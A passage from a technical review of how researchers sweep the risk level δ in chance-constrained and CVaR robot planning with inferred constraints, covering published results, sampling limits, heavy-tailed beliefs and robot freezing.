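The ratio c/p is the expected total cost if a robot could retry a plan until it succeeded, with independent attempts that each cost c and succeed with probability p. A plan that costs 10 and is safe with probability 0.9 scores 11.1, so the planner chooses it over a plan that costs 8 and is safe with probability 0.6, which scores 13.3. The planner therefore sets the risk level itself, and the user has no δ to vary.

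| Task and measure | Planner using the belief | More cautious or sampled alternative | Optimistic planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadrotor with a payload, average violations | 0.54 | 1.30 (obeys sampled constraints) | 9.10 |
| Quadrotor in a maze, average control effort | 1.28 | 6.29 (obeys every possible constraint) | 5.51 |

In the payload task, a quadrotor carries an unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. Seven constraint parameters must be inferred from one demonstration. No plan satisfies every possible constraint, because flying over every possible obstacle might take more thrust than the unknown limit allows, and the robot has only 30 time steps. The first plan that the belief-based planner found was safe under 69% of the possible constraints, so δ was 31%. If a sweep had set δ to 10%, this planner would have returned no plan.

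The sampled alternative draws possible constraints at random, one at a time, and satisfies all of them, stopping when the next one would leave no valid plan. The belief-based planner instead chooses which constraints to leave out, much as Campi and Garatti's method benefits from choosing which samples to discard. The optimistic planner avoids only the region that is certainly unsafe, plus a small margin, and replans each time it violates a constraint.

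The maze has five partly known obstacles and 30 constraint parameters. The planner that obeyed every possible constraint took a long detour and used about five times the control effort of the belief-based planner. The optimistic planner used about four times the belief-based planner's effort because it explored a likely dead end and had to turn back. The gap was larger in a third test, with a robot arm beside a storage rack. The arm's joints moved 8.2 radians in total under the belief-based planner and 143.3 under an optimistic one.

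These comparisons are good evidence for planning with the belief, but they give little guidance on where to set δ. Each strategy gives one point, at a risk level that nobody chose. The robots also replan when their sensors detect a constraint, so the violation counts reflect the sensors and the replanning as well as the caution of the first plan. In both quadrotor tasks, Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints from the planner's own belief, so the results show how the strategies compare when that belief is correct. Their framework includes a version that finds the plan with the lowest objective value for a fixed δ, and a researcher could do a proper sweep by running it at several values.

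### A sweep of the map

The Gaussian process planner that Chou and colleagues published in 2021 takes δ as an input. It grows a tree of possible motions from the starting point. For each new point, it evaluates the learned constraint along the whole path so far, which gives a joint normal distribution over the constraint values. It keeps the point only if the probability that the whole path is safe is at least 1 − δ. All the plans in the paper use a safety probability of 0.9, or δ = 10%.

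The paper does vary caution in a related test, which measures the learned map of safe and unsafe states without planning on it. A state counts as safe only if the predicted constraint value, plus a buffer of some number of standard deviations, stays on the safe side. Under a normal distribution each buffer corresponds to a risk level for a single state. For the hilly terrain of the car task and the tree-shaped obstacle of a quadrotor task, the errors were:

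| Buffer (standard deviations) | δ for one state | Car: unsafe states marked safe | Car: safe states marked unsafe | Tree: unsafe states marked safe | Tree: safe states marked unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.74% | 0.42% | 0.59% | 0.73% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.32% | 58.8% | 0.06% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.07% | 64.8% | 0.004% | 31.4% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 0.04% | 66.3% | 0.000% | 37.8% |

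For the car, nearly all the safe space lost to caution is lost in the first standard deviation. Going from 50% to 16% wrongly closes off more than half the map, while going from 16% to 1% adds only 7.5 percentage points. This is probably because the Gaussian process is very uncertain wherever it has no demonstrations, so even a modest buffer rules out almost everything far from the data. The tree's curve is more gradual, so a user who set δ for the car task by analogy with the tree would misjudge how much of the map each extra step of caution wrongly closes off.

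How much reward a robot loses when part of the map closes depends on its route. A robot that stays close to the demonstrations may lose none, while another may lose its only path to the goal. The table also applies the risk level δ to each state, while the planner applies it to the whole path. If a path passed through ten states with independent 10% risks, it would be safe only 35% of the time. Neighbouring states usually have correlated risks, so the real gap is smaller, but a δ of 10% still means something quite different for a single state than for a whole path.

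The planner returns the first path it finds, which is rarely the shortest, so a sweep would need many plans at each risk level to separate the effect of δ from random variation between paths. The learned constraint does not depend on δ, so every plan can reuse it. A plan for the car takes about three minutes, so one plan at each of ten levels would take half an hour.

The sweep could also be run on language models. Developers can train a cost model on human labels of harmful answers, and that model is an inferred constraint with its own uncertainty. The sweep would vary how much of this uncertainty the language model's policy has to guard against. Published examples are hard to find. Varying the limit on average predicted cost is a different test, because it changes how much predicted cost is allowed and leaves the risk level the same.

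### Learning with δ or only planning with it

If λ shapes the learned constraint, as in Blocked Walker, the sweep measures the whole pipeline. Users of that pipeline need this result, but it doesn't separate the effect of a different belief about the constraint from the effect of a more cautious plan. If δ is used only at planning time, as in the Gaussian process planner, every point on the curve is based on the same belief about the constraint, so the sweep isolates the effect of caution.

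Some methods don't belong to the second group even though they use the risk level only when updating the policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) applies a risk measure such as CVaR to the inferred cost in this update. The risk measure covers randomness in the environment, while a separate part of the method deals with uncertainty about the constraint. But the algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the constraint, which it learns by contrasting the policy's behaviour with the expert's. Changing the risk level changes the policy's behaviour, and therefore the learned constraint. To measure the effect of caution alone, a researcher would have to finish learning the constraint, freeze it, and then retrain the policy at each risk level.

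### A protocol for new sweeps

The simplest sound design is to learn the constraint once, freeze it, and vary only δ. Where the method doesn't allow this, the researcher should keep the demonstrations, the budget and every other setting the same at each risk level. The VICRL results suggest that retuning at each level can by itself move the policy along the trade-off curve.

Spacing the risk levels by equal steps in the normal quantile works better than spacing them by equal steps in confidence. In the corridor, raising confidence from 50% to 70% moves the robot's stopping point back by 1.05 m, while raising it from 90% to 99% moves it back by 2.1 m. With equal quantile steps, risk levels of 50%, 16%, 2.3% and 0.13% would stop the robot at 10, 8, 6 and 4 m.

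Researchers should test every risk level on the same cases. Suppose a researcher compares δ = 5% with δ = 10% on 200 corridors each. If each level gets a fresh set of corridors, the difference between the two violation rates has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. If both levels use the same set, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, because only corridors whose limit lies between the two stopping points affect the difference.

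Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's violation rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent cases with no violations, because zero violations in n cases rules out rates above roughly 3/n. Repeated runs in one environment do not count as independent cases here. Blocked Walker has 50 seeds but only one true constraint, so its error bars reflect variation in training and motion, not in the constraint.

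The number of training runs also matters. Papadopoulos and Vouros trained each method with three seeds. In a task where a car has to press buttons, SafeQIL's average cost was 70, with a standard deviation of 73 across seeds. The standard error is therefore 42, which is too large to rank SafeQIL against VICRL, whose average cost was 35. With 50 seeds and the same spread, the standard error would be about 10.

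For each risk level, the researcher should report the violation rate and the average reward over all runs, with the reward on violation-free runs in an extra column if useful. A single combined score can hide a policy that has stopped doing the task. Papadopoulos and Vouros rank methods by the percentage fall in cost divided by the percentage fall in reward, both relative to an agent trained without constraints. SafeQIL has the best ratio in the goal task with 40 demonstrations, at 0.38. A robot that stood still in a safe spot would score higher, at 1.0, because its cost and reward would both fall by 100%.

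## When more caution does not cost reward

Many more researchers have varied the risk level in tasks where a designer specified the constraint than in tasks where the agent had to infer it. In some of these experiments, the more cautious policy breaks the constraint less often and also does the task better. Loosening the risk limit can't lower the best attainable reward, so either training failed to find a better policy at the looser setting, or the reported measure of success differs from the reward.

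### A crash ends the run

He and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal in a 10 m by 10 m arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. Their constraint applies CVaR to the number of time steps the robot spends too close to an obstacle, with a budget of 10 steps. They trained it at three risk levels:

| δ | Reached the goal | Collided | Safe states, all runs | Safe states, runs ending in collision |
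| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 86.0% | 12.0% | 98.7% | 87.3% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 97.6% | 92.1% |
| 10% | 98.3% | 1.7% | 99.1% | 94.4% |

A state counts as safe if none of nine test actions would hit an obstacle within the next control step. These actions span what the policy might do given small sensor errors. Tightening δ from 90% to 10% improved every column, although the share of safe states over all runs dipped at 50%.

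A collision ends the run before the robot reaches the goal, so the first two columns measure almost the same thing. They add up to 98%, 100% and 100%, and the missing 2% are runs that timed out. This means that nearly every collision that caution prevents becomes a success.

If a run that survives earns R and a run that crashes earns nothing, the average reward is R times the probability of survival. More caution raises this average when it increases the probability of survival by a larger factor than it reduces R. Suppose a direct route earns 10 if the run survives but crashes 12% of the time, so it averages 8.8. A detour that earns 9.5 and crashes 2% of the time averages 9.3, so it is safer and also earns more on average. A detour that earns 8.9 with the same 2% crash rate averages 8.7, slightly less than the direct route.

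This explains why caution can help, but not why training at δ = 90% failed to find the better behaviour. A rival method in the same experiment, which penalises average cost, reached the goal in 90% of runs with a 4% collision rate. Its policy spent an average of 1.17 steps per run too close to an obstacle, so its average over the worst 90% of runs is at most 1.3, far below the budget of 10. The policy trained at δ = 90% reached the goal less often and collided more often than this policy, which its own constraint allowed. The budget was so loose that the constraint at 90% may have had little effect on training.

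The evidence is also weak. He et al. trained with five random seeds and tested each resulting model on ten pairs of start and goal. If each figure comes from 50 runs, the three settings had about 6, 5 and 1 collisions, and a gap as wide as 6 to 1 would occur by chance about one time in nine. The reported spread at δ = 10% is 4.9 points around a mean of 98.3%. The averages for five seeds can't vary that much around this mean because none can exceed 100%, so the spread must have been calculated from some other set of results.

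### When the run continues

In the navigation tasks used by Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, a violation neither ends the run nor changes what happens next. They compared an unconstrained agent with one trained under a CVaR constraint, which had zero cost in all four tasks:

| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, constrained |
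| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button | 150.8 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

In three of the tasks, the constrained agent clearly earned less than the unconstrained one, losing between 35% and 89% of the reward. In Push it earned more, but the unconstrained agent had barely learned the task, since it was free to use the same policy and earn 2.4. Lee and colleagues suggest that constraints can guide an agent towards good behaviour. This is plausible as a claim about training, but each figure is an average over only ten episodes.

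McCarthy and colleagues provide a sweep with ten seeds per setting. They compare a standard risk-averse method, WCSAC, with their own variant, ORAC, which has the same constraint but explores more optimistically during training. The tasks are navigation benchmarks in which a collision adds to the cost and the run goes on:

| Method | PointGoal cost | PointGoal reward | PointButton cost | PointButton reward |
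| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint on average cost | 15.5 | 35.1 | 19.7 | 14.6 |
| WCSAC, δ = 50% | 5.0 | 33.8 | 6.7 | 14.2 |
| ORAC, δ = 50% | 4.9 | 34.2 | 5.4 | 13.9 |
| WCSAC, δ = 25% | 3.9 | 32.1 | 4.7 | 10.1 |
| ORAC, δ = 25% | 3.9 | 32.8 | 4.7 | 11.2 |

In PointButton, moving from the average-cost constraint to WCSAC at δ = 50% reduces the cost by two thirds and the reward by only 3%. Lowering δ to 25% reduces the cost by another 30%, but also reduces the reward by 29%. The first step looks favorable partly because the average-cost agent exceeded its cost budget of 10 in both tasks.

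In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) tried δ = 100%, 75%, 50% and 20%, and found that stricter levels lowered the average cost while returns stayed competitive. They show this only as training curves, and 20% is still a mild setting for a safety constraint.

Caution can also have a price that neither success nor violations reveal. *Belief-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion* (2025) describes a planner for robots that save energy by switching sensors off. The test kept the trained networks frozen and changed only the risk level:

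| δ | Reached the goal | Violations | Sensor energy, relative to always on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 96.8% | 1.61% | 41.1% |
| 5% | 98.1% | 0.57% | 44.0% |
| 1% | 97.7% | 0.43% | 48.1% |

Going from 10% to 1% did not worsen the first two measures, but it used 17% more sensor energy. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) reports a similar pattern for drones flying among moving obstacles. Energy use rose consistently with caution, while the share that survived had no simple relationship with the risk level.

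### Caution about a belief

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies CVaR to an agent's belief about its current state. This is closer to planning with an inferred constraint than applying CVaR to the total cost of a run. The agent cannot observe its state exactly, so it keeps 200 weighted guesses. An ordinary planner scores an action by its average immediate cost over all the guesses, while this one uses the average over the worst δ share. The rest of the planning algorithm is unchanged.

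The experiments covered six values of δ, from 1% to 100%, with 300 episodes each. At 100% the two planners should behave alike, and their costs are close. In LightDark, a navigation task with obstacles, the costs are 109.9 and 107.3. In ContinuousLaserTag, a pursuit task with two danger areas, they are 13.6 and 14.6. In that task, the CVaR planner's cost stays near 20 at every δ of 50% or below, while the ordinary planner's cost rises to 167.1 at δ = 1%.

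The ordinary planner takes no risk level, so it acts the same way at every point on the plot. Its cost climbs only because the cost plotted at each δ is itself a CVaR at that δ. A step inside a danger area earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 90 with probability 0.1. For an agent that is certainly inside, the average cost of the step is 0, but its CVaR is 10 at δ = 50%, 30 at δ = 25%, and 90 at δ = 10% or below. If only part of the belief lies inside the area, the CVaR can keep rising as δ falls below 10%.

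The CVaR planner's flat line is more informative, because the score of a fixed policy cannot fall as the measure gets stricter. But comparing behaviour across risk levels requires a measure that does not depend on δ, such as the number of steps spent in a danger area. Pariente and Indelman report such measures only at δ = 10%.

At that level, caution improved both safety and average return in LightDark. With the POMCPOW search algorithm, obstacle hits fell from 2.28 to 0.45 per episode and the average return rose from −104.1 to −23.3. But a planner that maximises average return can't get a lower average than a cautious one if it searches well. Each hit lowers the return by 40 on average, so avoiding obstacles would have raised the ordinary planner's return too. The ordinary planner had only four seconds to plan each step, and Pariente and Indelman had tuned its search settings to minimise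 the CVaR cost instead of the average cost. The result therefore shows that the ordinary planner was weak, and does not show that caution comes without a loss of reward.

### What carries over to inferred constraints

More caution raises reward in the robot arena because a violation there stops the robot from earning more. Many inferred constraints can be violated without that effect. A car that follows too closely usually still arrives, and the corridor robot keeps earning a unit per metre after it crosses the limit. For constraints like these, the tasks where the run continues after a violation are the better guide, and in those tasks, as in Blocked Walker, reward falls as caution increases.

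Even if a violation ends the run, the benefit of caution depends on whether the robot's belief about the limit is right. Suppose crossing the limit in the corridor ends the run with no reward. If the robot's belief is correct, the best δ is about 14%, and any looser setting reduces both safety and reward. Now suppose the real limits average 12 m instead of 10 m, with the same standard deviation. The best stopping point becomes 9.5 m, or δ = 41% under the robot's belief. Tightening δ to 14% then lowers the average reward from 8.5 to 7.7, because the inferred constraint makes the robot avoid some places that are safe.

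The difficulty of training at strict levels does carry over, because it comes from estimating the tail of a cost distribution. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated CVaR is at most the root-mean-square error of the learned cost quantiles divided by √δ. Lowering δ from 20% to 1% makes this bound 4.5 times larger. A policy trained at a strict level may therefore fall well short of the frontier, which would overstate how much reward is lost to caution.

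### Telling a real trade-off from poor training

The first check is to plot every setting's reward against its violations, with a measure of violation that stays the same throughout, and look for settings that another setting beats on both. Pariente and Indelman's results at δ = 10% include a good test case. A robot has to push an object to a goal past an obstacle, and they tried two search algorithms with three ways of scoring cost:

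| Search algorithm | Cost measure | Collisions per episode | Reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PFT-DPW | Average | 2.83 | 68% |
| PFT-DPW | CVaR over future beliefs | 3.60 | 59% |
| PFT-DPW | CVaR over the current belief | 1.78 | 27% |
| POMCPOW | Average | 2.79 | 64% |
| POMCPOW | CVaR over future beliefs | 2.18 | 71% |
| POMCPOW | CVaR over the current belief | 1.66 | 33% |

Only the last two rows still show a trade-off between caution and reward. With POMCPOW, replacing the average with CVaR over the current belief seems to prevent 1.13 collisions per episode and lower success by 31 percentage points. But CVaR over future beliefs prevents 0.61 of those collisions with no loss of success. Switching from that to CVaR over the current belief prevents the other 0.52 and lowers success by 38 points. The trade-off is real, since the object has to pass close to the obstacle, and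 it is steeper than the comparison with the average suggests.

The next check is to retrain with more seeds. In the maze with a guard, McCarthy and colleagues found that WCSAC learned the safe long route in only 3 of 10 training runs when the guard appeared 10% of the time. Some agents got stuck and took neither route. Someone who trained a single seed would probably have concluded that δ = 5% made the goal unreachable. ORAC, which differs only in how it explores, found the route in 8 of 10 runs. At WCSAC's success rate, at least one of five seeds would find the route 83% of the time. The researcher should choose the best seed on one set of test runs and measure it on another, so that a lucky score is not mistaken for a better policy.

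Changing the training algorithm can reveal more than running extra seeds about whether policies are on the true frontier. *SHAPO* (2026) applies a different policy optimiser to existing safe-learning algorithms and reports a better frontier of return against cost in every setting, so the original policies were not on the true frontier. In small problems, an exact method can settle the question. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) computes optimal values for all its discrete budget levels in a single run, which gives policies for many risk levels. In its test, the simulated robot entered fewer craters as risk aversion increased.

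The last check is to compare methods at matched violation rates instead of matched δ. In PointButton at δ = 50%, ORAC earns slightly less reward than WCSAC (13.9 against 14.2), but its cost is also lower (5.4 against 6.7). Choosing at random between WCSAC's two policies could also bring the cost down to 5.4, but the reward would then be 11.5. At equal cost, ORAC's reward is therefore 2.4 higher, although this lead is unproven because both cost and reward are uncertain.

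At δ = 25%, the two methods already have the same cost, 4.7, and ORAC has the higher reward, 11.2 compared with 10.1. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across seeds, the standard error of that reward gap is about 1.5, so ten seeds per method are too few to tell whether the rewards differ. Each method would need about 77 seeds for a gap of this size to reach two standard errors.

McCarthy and colleagues have stronger evidence from a simulated building, where the agent must keep the temperature comfortable through random power cuts. Caution does reduce reward here, because the agent can't prevent a power cut and can only store electricity for it. At δ = 5%, WCSAC earned −1,418, compared with −606 for the agent constrained on average cost. ORAC earned −1,299, almost three standard errors more than WCSAC, at nearly the same cost. WCSAC's poor exploration therefore accounts for about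 15% of the reward that seemed to be lost to caution.

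## What happens near the two ends

Few published sweeps go below δ = 5%, but the designer of a safety-critical robot may want 1% or 0.1%. At such strict levels, the plan depends on the far tail of the belief, where a few demonstrations give almost no evidence. At very loose levels, the planner can choose from many more plans and tends to choose ones that are riskier than estimated.

### Small changes in δ

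The corridor robot stops at 10 − 2z metres, where z is the normal quantile at 1 − δ. Differentiating this gives the speed at which the stopping point moves as δ changes:

dx/dδ = σ / φ(z)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the belief, 2 m, and φ is the bell-curve density. The density shrinks quickly in the tail, so the slope becomes very steep:

| δ | Stopping point | Metres per unit of δ | Metres per e-fold change in δ |
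| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7.44 m | 11 | 1.14 |
| 1% | 5.35 m | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 3.82 m | 594 | 0.59 |

Changing δ by 0.01 percentage points moves the robot about 1 mm when δ is 10% and 6 cm when δ is 0.1%. The effect of multiplying or dividing δ by e (about 2.72) is the slope times δ, which varies by only a factor of two over the whole table.

A sweep should therefore use a logarithmic scale, with a constant ratio between neighbouring levels. Levels of 30%, 10%, 3%, 1%, 0.3% and 0.1% stop the robot at 8.95, 7.44, 6.24, 5.35, 4.50 and 3.82 m. With ten evenly spaced levels over the same range, about half of the distance between the first and last stops would fall between the two strictest levels and go unmeasured. Equal steps in the normal quantile would space the stops exactly evenly, but only if the belief is normal. Logarithmic steps don't depend on that assumption, though they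 may need extra levels where the measured curve changes quickly.

The slope also rises at the loose end. Raising δ from 90% to 99% moves the robot from 12.6 m to 14.7 m, although the logarithm of δ hardly changes. Spacing the levels by equal ratios of 1 − δ instead would make that end easier to measure.

### The assumed tail

The robot stays at the start when the posterior probability that the limit lies at or behind the start exceeds δ. Under the normal belief, the start is five standard deviations from the mean, so this happens only when δ falls to about 3 in 10 million, a value unlikely to be set by accident.

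That reassuring number comes almost entirely from the normal curve. Suppose the robot trusts only its mean and standard deviation, and wants a guarantee for every distribution that has them. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that the limit is at least t metres closer than the mean:

Pr(limit ≤ 10 − t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives a distribution-free safety margin of t = σ√((1 − δ)/δ). At δ = 1/26, or 3.8%, this margin reaches 10 m and the robot stays at the start. *Risk Bounded Nonlinear Robot Motion Planning With Integrated Perception & Control* (2022) uses the same multiplier, √((1 − δ)/δ), to keep a robot away from moving obstacles. *(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (2021), a worked simulation example, plots it against the normal multiplier and shows that it is more conservative. As δ falls, the distribution-free margin grows from 2.3 times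 the normal one at 10% to 4.3 times at 1% and 10 times at 0.1%.

Cantelli's bound is exact for the distribution that puts the limit at the start with probability 1/26 and at 10.4 m otherwise, which gives a mean of 10 m and a standard deviation of 2 m. Few learned beliefs look like that. *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (2020) calls the bound excessively conservative for many applications and notes that it is often sharp only for discrete distributions. If the belief has a single peak, a sharper inequality multiplies the bound by 4/9 at small δ, and the robot then stays put only when δ is below 1.7%.

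A heavy-tailed belief lies between these cases. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation, gives a probability of 0.16% that the limit is at or behind the start. The four assumptions compare as follows:

| Belief | Stop at δ = 10% | Stop at δ = 5% | Stop at δ = 1% | Robot stays at the start below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 7.44 m | 6.71 m | 5.35 m | 0.00003% |
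| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 8.11 m | 7.28 m | 4.76 m | 0.16% |
| Any distribution with one peak | 6.29 m | 4.38 m | 0 m | 1.7% |
| Any distribution | 4.00 m | 1.28 m | 0 m | 3.8% |

With δ = 0.1%, a user gets 3.8 m of progress under the normal belief and none under the t-distribution, even though both have the same mean and standard deviation.

At risk levels of 10% and 5%, the robot goes further under the heavy-tailed belief (a t-distribution) than under the normal one, because the heavy-tailed belief also has more probability near its centre. Results at these mild levels therefore don't show how heavy the tail is. Stopping at 6 m carries a risk of about 2% under both beliefs. Stopping at 2 m instead cuts the risk to 0.003% under the normal belief, but only to 0.31% under the heavy-tailed one.

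*The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) proves a general version of this for problems where a planner buys capacity to meet uncertain demand. As δ approaches zero, the lowest cost grows like a power of log(1/δ) if demand is light-tailed and like a power of 1/δ if it is heavy-tailed. In one of the paper's examples, where five factories supply 50 distribution centres, tightening δ from 1% to 0.1% raises the cost, by the paper's scaling rule, by about 39% when demand follows a gamma distribution and about 147% when it follows a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution.

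They also find that some popular ways of guarding against a wrong distribution, including those based only on moments such as the mean and variance, make the cost grow far faster than the problem requires. Keeping the distribution of each uncertain quantity and guarding only against errors in how the quantities depend on one another raises the cost by at most a constant factor. For an inferred constraint, this favours specifying a plausible heavy-tailed belief over using Cantelli's bound. The bound is still a useful check at risk levels of about 10%, but below a few percent it is usually so cautious that the robot doesn't move.

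The choice between a chance constraint and CVaR affects the margin less than the shape of the belief's tail does. Under the normal belief, the CVaR margin is 37% larger than the chance-constraint margin at δ = 10% but only 9% larger at δ = 0.1%. Under the t-distribution, the difference approaches 50% as δ shrinks.

A planner can also reach the strict end without the user asking for it. The planner in *Risk Bounded Nonlinear Robot Motion Planning* divides the total δ among the obstacles. With ten obstacles and a total of 10%, an equal split gives each of them 1%. The normal margin then grows from 1.28 to 2.33 standard deviations, and the distribution-free margin grows from 3 to nearly 10.

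### What a finite sample can resolve

Many planners have no formula for the posterior and work from N samples of it. If a plan's posterior risk is p, the share of samples in which it breaks the constraint estimates p with a relative standard error of:

√((1 − p) / (pN))

With N = 100 samples, the relative error is 30% for a risk of 10%, about 100% for a risk of 1%, and over 300% for a risk of 0.1%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 9,900 samples at a 1% risk and ten times as many at 0.1%.

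In the corridor, a robot with 100 sampled limits can't ignore any of them once δ is below 1%. It stops at the nearest one, whether the user asked for 0.9%, 0.1% or 0.001%. The nearest limit is at 5.0 m on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 m between batches of samples. The exact stopping point for 0.1% is 3.8 m, and a plan from 100 samples meets that risk level only 10% of the time. A plan from about 3,000 samples would meet it 95% of the time.

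The measured curve therefore goes flat below 1/N, because the planner has no more samples to account for and stops getting more cautious. A reader could wrongly conclude that extreme caution has no added downside. With a sampled planner, paralysis may not show up at all, because the closest of a few samples will rarely be extreme enough to keep the robot at the start.

Deo and Murthy measured this with 1,000 samples, for target levels from 20% down to 0.001%. The sampled plans missed every target below 1% by a wide margin, and none achieved a true violation probability under 0.1%. With N samples, a plan whose true risk is just under 1/N breaks the constraint in fewer than one sample on average, so its estimated risk is often zero. Deo and Murthy put the chance of a zero estimate at 50% or more, but it is about 37% when the true risk is close to 1/N.

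A plan that satisfies every sampled constraint can still be risky when there are few samples. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) gives an example of a plan that meets all five sampled constraints but has a 20% chance of violating the next one. Requiring some slack in each of the five reduces that probability to zero in the example. Slack lowers the reward, and the right amount depends on how much the unsampled constraints can differ from the sampled ones.

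Fitting a distribution to the samples avoids the 1/N floor but leaves errors in the fitted mean and variance. *Using Uncertainty Data in Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning* (2019) solved a one-variable problem 10,000 times from fresh data, treating the estimated mean and variance as exact. The resulting plans failed the chance constraint about 51% of the time, as expected when the estimates are as likely to be too lenient as too strict. Widening the constraint to cover the error in the estimates made the plans satisfy the chance constraint every time. A purely sampled approach would have needed 291 samples for the same confidence.

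Deo and Murthy propose a third option, which is to solve the problem at levels the data can support and then extrapolate the plans to smaller δ with their scaling rule. This can produce good plans with risks far below 1/N. It needs a problem in which scaling up the whole plan makes it proportionally safer, as with spare capacity, and I would not expect it to work for steering around obstacles. -

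Pariente and Indelman prove an error bound for their CVaR planner that requires a number of samples growing roughly as 1/δ². They call this requirement conservative, and they report strong results at δ = 10% with 200 samples, well below it. Their sweep over risk levels also used 200 samples throughout, so at δ = 1% the worst share contains only two samples if all are weighted equally. When they raised the number to 500 in the pursuit task, the costs of both the cautious and the ordinary planner went up, probably because handling more samples left less of the four-second limit for searching ahead.

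### How paralysis shows

The clearest sign that δ is too low is that the solver returns no plan, as would have happened at a strict δ in the payload task of Chou and colleagues. Running their search for the smallest workable δ before a sweep shows where the trade-off curve begins.

Some planners respond to an infeasible problem by dropping constraints until they find a plan. This keeps the robot moving but hides the fact that the original problem was infeasible, because the log still lists the risk level the user requested. The planner should report the posterior risk of the plan it returns.

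A solver can also find a plan that is poor. If the region that is safe under every candidate constraint is tiny or disconnected, the only route left may be a long detour, as in the quadrotor maze.

The performance of robots in crowds declines more gradually. In the extreme case, called the freezing robot problem, the planner judges every forward path unsafe and the robot stops. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the trouble starts much earlier, for example when a car creeps across an intersection. It cites one experiment in which performance became three times worse as crowd density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot didn't freeze until density reached 0.55. A test that counts only complete stops would miss most of this decline.

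Raising δ doesn't always unfreeze the robot. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes one cause that a higher δ would help with, in which cautious predictions for each pedestrian combine to block every path. But it also reports the argument that a robot with perfect predictions can still freeze if it doesn't expect people to make room for it. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes another cause, in which two routes score almost equally and waiting one more step always scores slightly better than starting on either. One test is to replay the same scene with δ ten times larger. If the robot still doesn't move, the risk level is probably not the reason.

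An agent can also keep moving but give up on the task. In Pariente and Indelman's object-pushing test, the robot made detours or abandoned the push under the cautious planners, which reached the goal in about 30% of runs. Their Pac-Man test has no goal to miss, so the problem shows up only in the return. With one of the search algorithms, CVaR at δ = 10% reduced collisions with ghosts from 0.73 to 0.53 per episode, but the average return fell from −5.2 to −14.3. Each collision subtracts 20 points on average, so avoiding collisions saved at most 4 points, while the agent lost at least 9 points of other reward.

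The last sign is a sudden change of route. *Multiple-Hypothesis Path Planning with Uncertain Object Detections* (2023) shows a robot that crashes in a gap between obstacles at a lower safety threshold and avoids the gap at a higher one. A planner that considered only the shortest path drove right up to a cluster of obstacles before finding that no way through was 95% likely to be safe, and had to turn back. Where two neighbouring levels in a sweep give different routes, it is worth testing more levels between them to locate the switching point. A δ very close to that point is fragile because a slightly different belief would change the robot's route.

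### Plans that are riskier than they look

At the permissive end, the main problem is that the planner searches for high-reward plans but can only estimate their risks. Some estimates are too low, so some plans pass the test when they shouldn't.

Suppose a robot has 50 routes that earn more than the safe ones, each with a true risk of 10%, and the user sets δ = 5%. The robot estimates each route's risk from a separate batch of 100 posterior samples, so a route passes if five or fewer samples show a violation. Each route has a 5.8% chance of passing by luck. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is about 95%, so the robot will nearly always take a route with twice the allowed risk.

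This is a form of the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that the probability of being too optimistic about the chosen solution does not vanish as the sample grows, although the error shrinks.

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, study such a choice for maintenance schedules and medical treatments with a limited budget. They estimate the full distribution of each strategy's total cost and pick the best strategy whose chance of going over budget is small enough. Their method stayed within the budget where a rule based on point estimates exceeded it. Their guarantee covers all candidate strategies at once, and the required margin grows only with the logarithm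 of the number of candidates.

Under a standard bound of this kind, with 1,000 samples per plan and 95% confidence, the true risk exceeds the estimate by at most 3.9 percentage points for a single plan, 7.0 points for the worst of 1,000 plans and 9.2 points for the worst of a million. The margin therefore grows slowly as more plans are searched, but it is too wide for small values of δ. Sharper bounds help when a plan has few observed violations. If a plan has none in 1,000 samples, the bound on its true risk is about 1%, even when it is chosen from 1,000 plans.

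Checking the chosen plan on fresh posterior samples removes this kind of luck. It can't correct a posterior that is itself wrong, and selection makes such errors worse. Imagine several corridors whose real limits vary around 10 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. Demonstrations locate each limit with an error of 2 m, and the robot's belief is a normal distribution around that estimate, again with a standard deviation of 2 m. The robot enters the corridor where its belief lets it go furthest. It then breaks the real limit this often:

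| δ | One corridor | Best of two | Best of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 72% | 98% |

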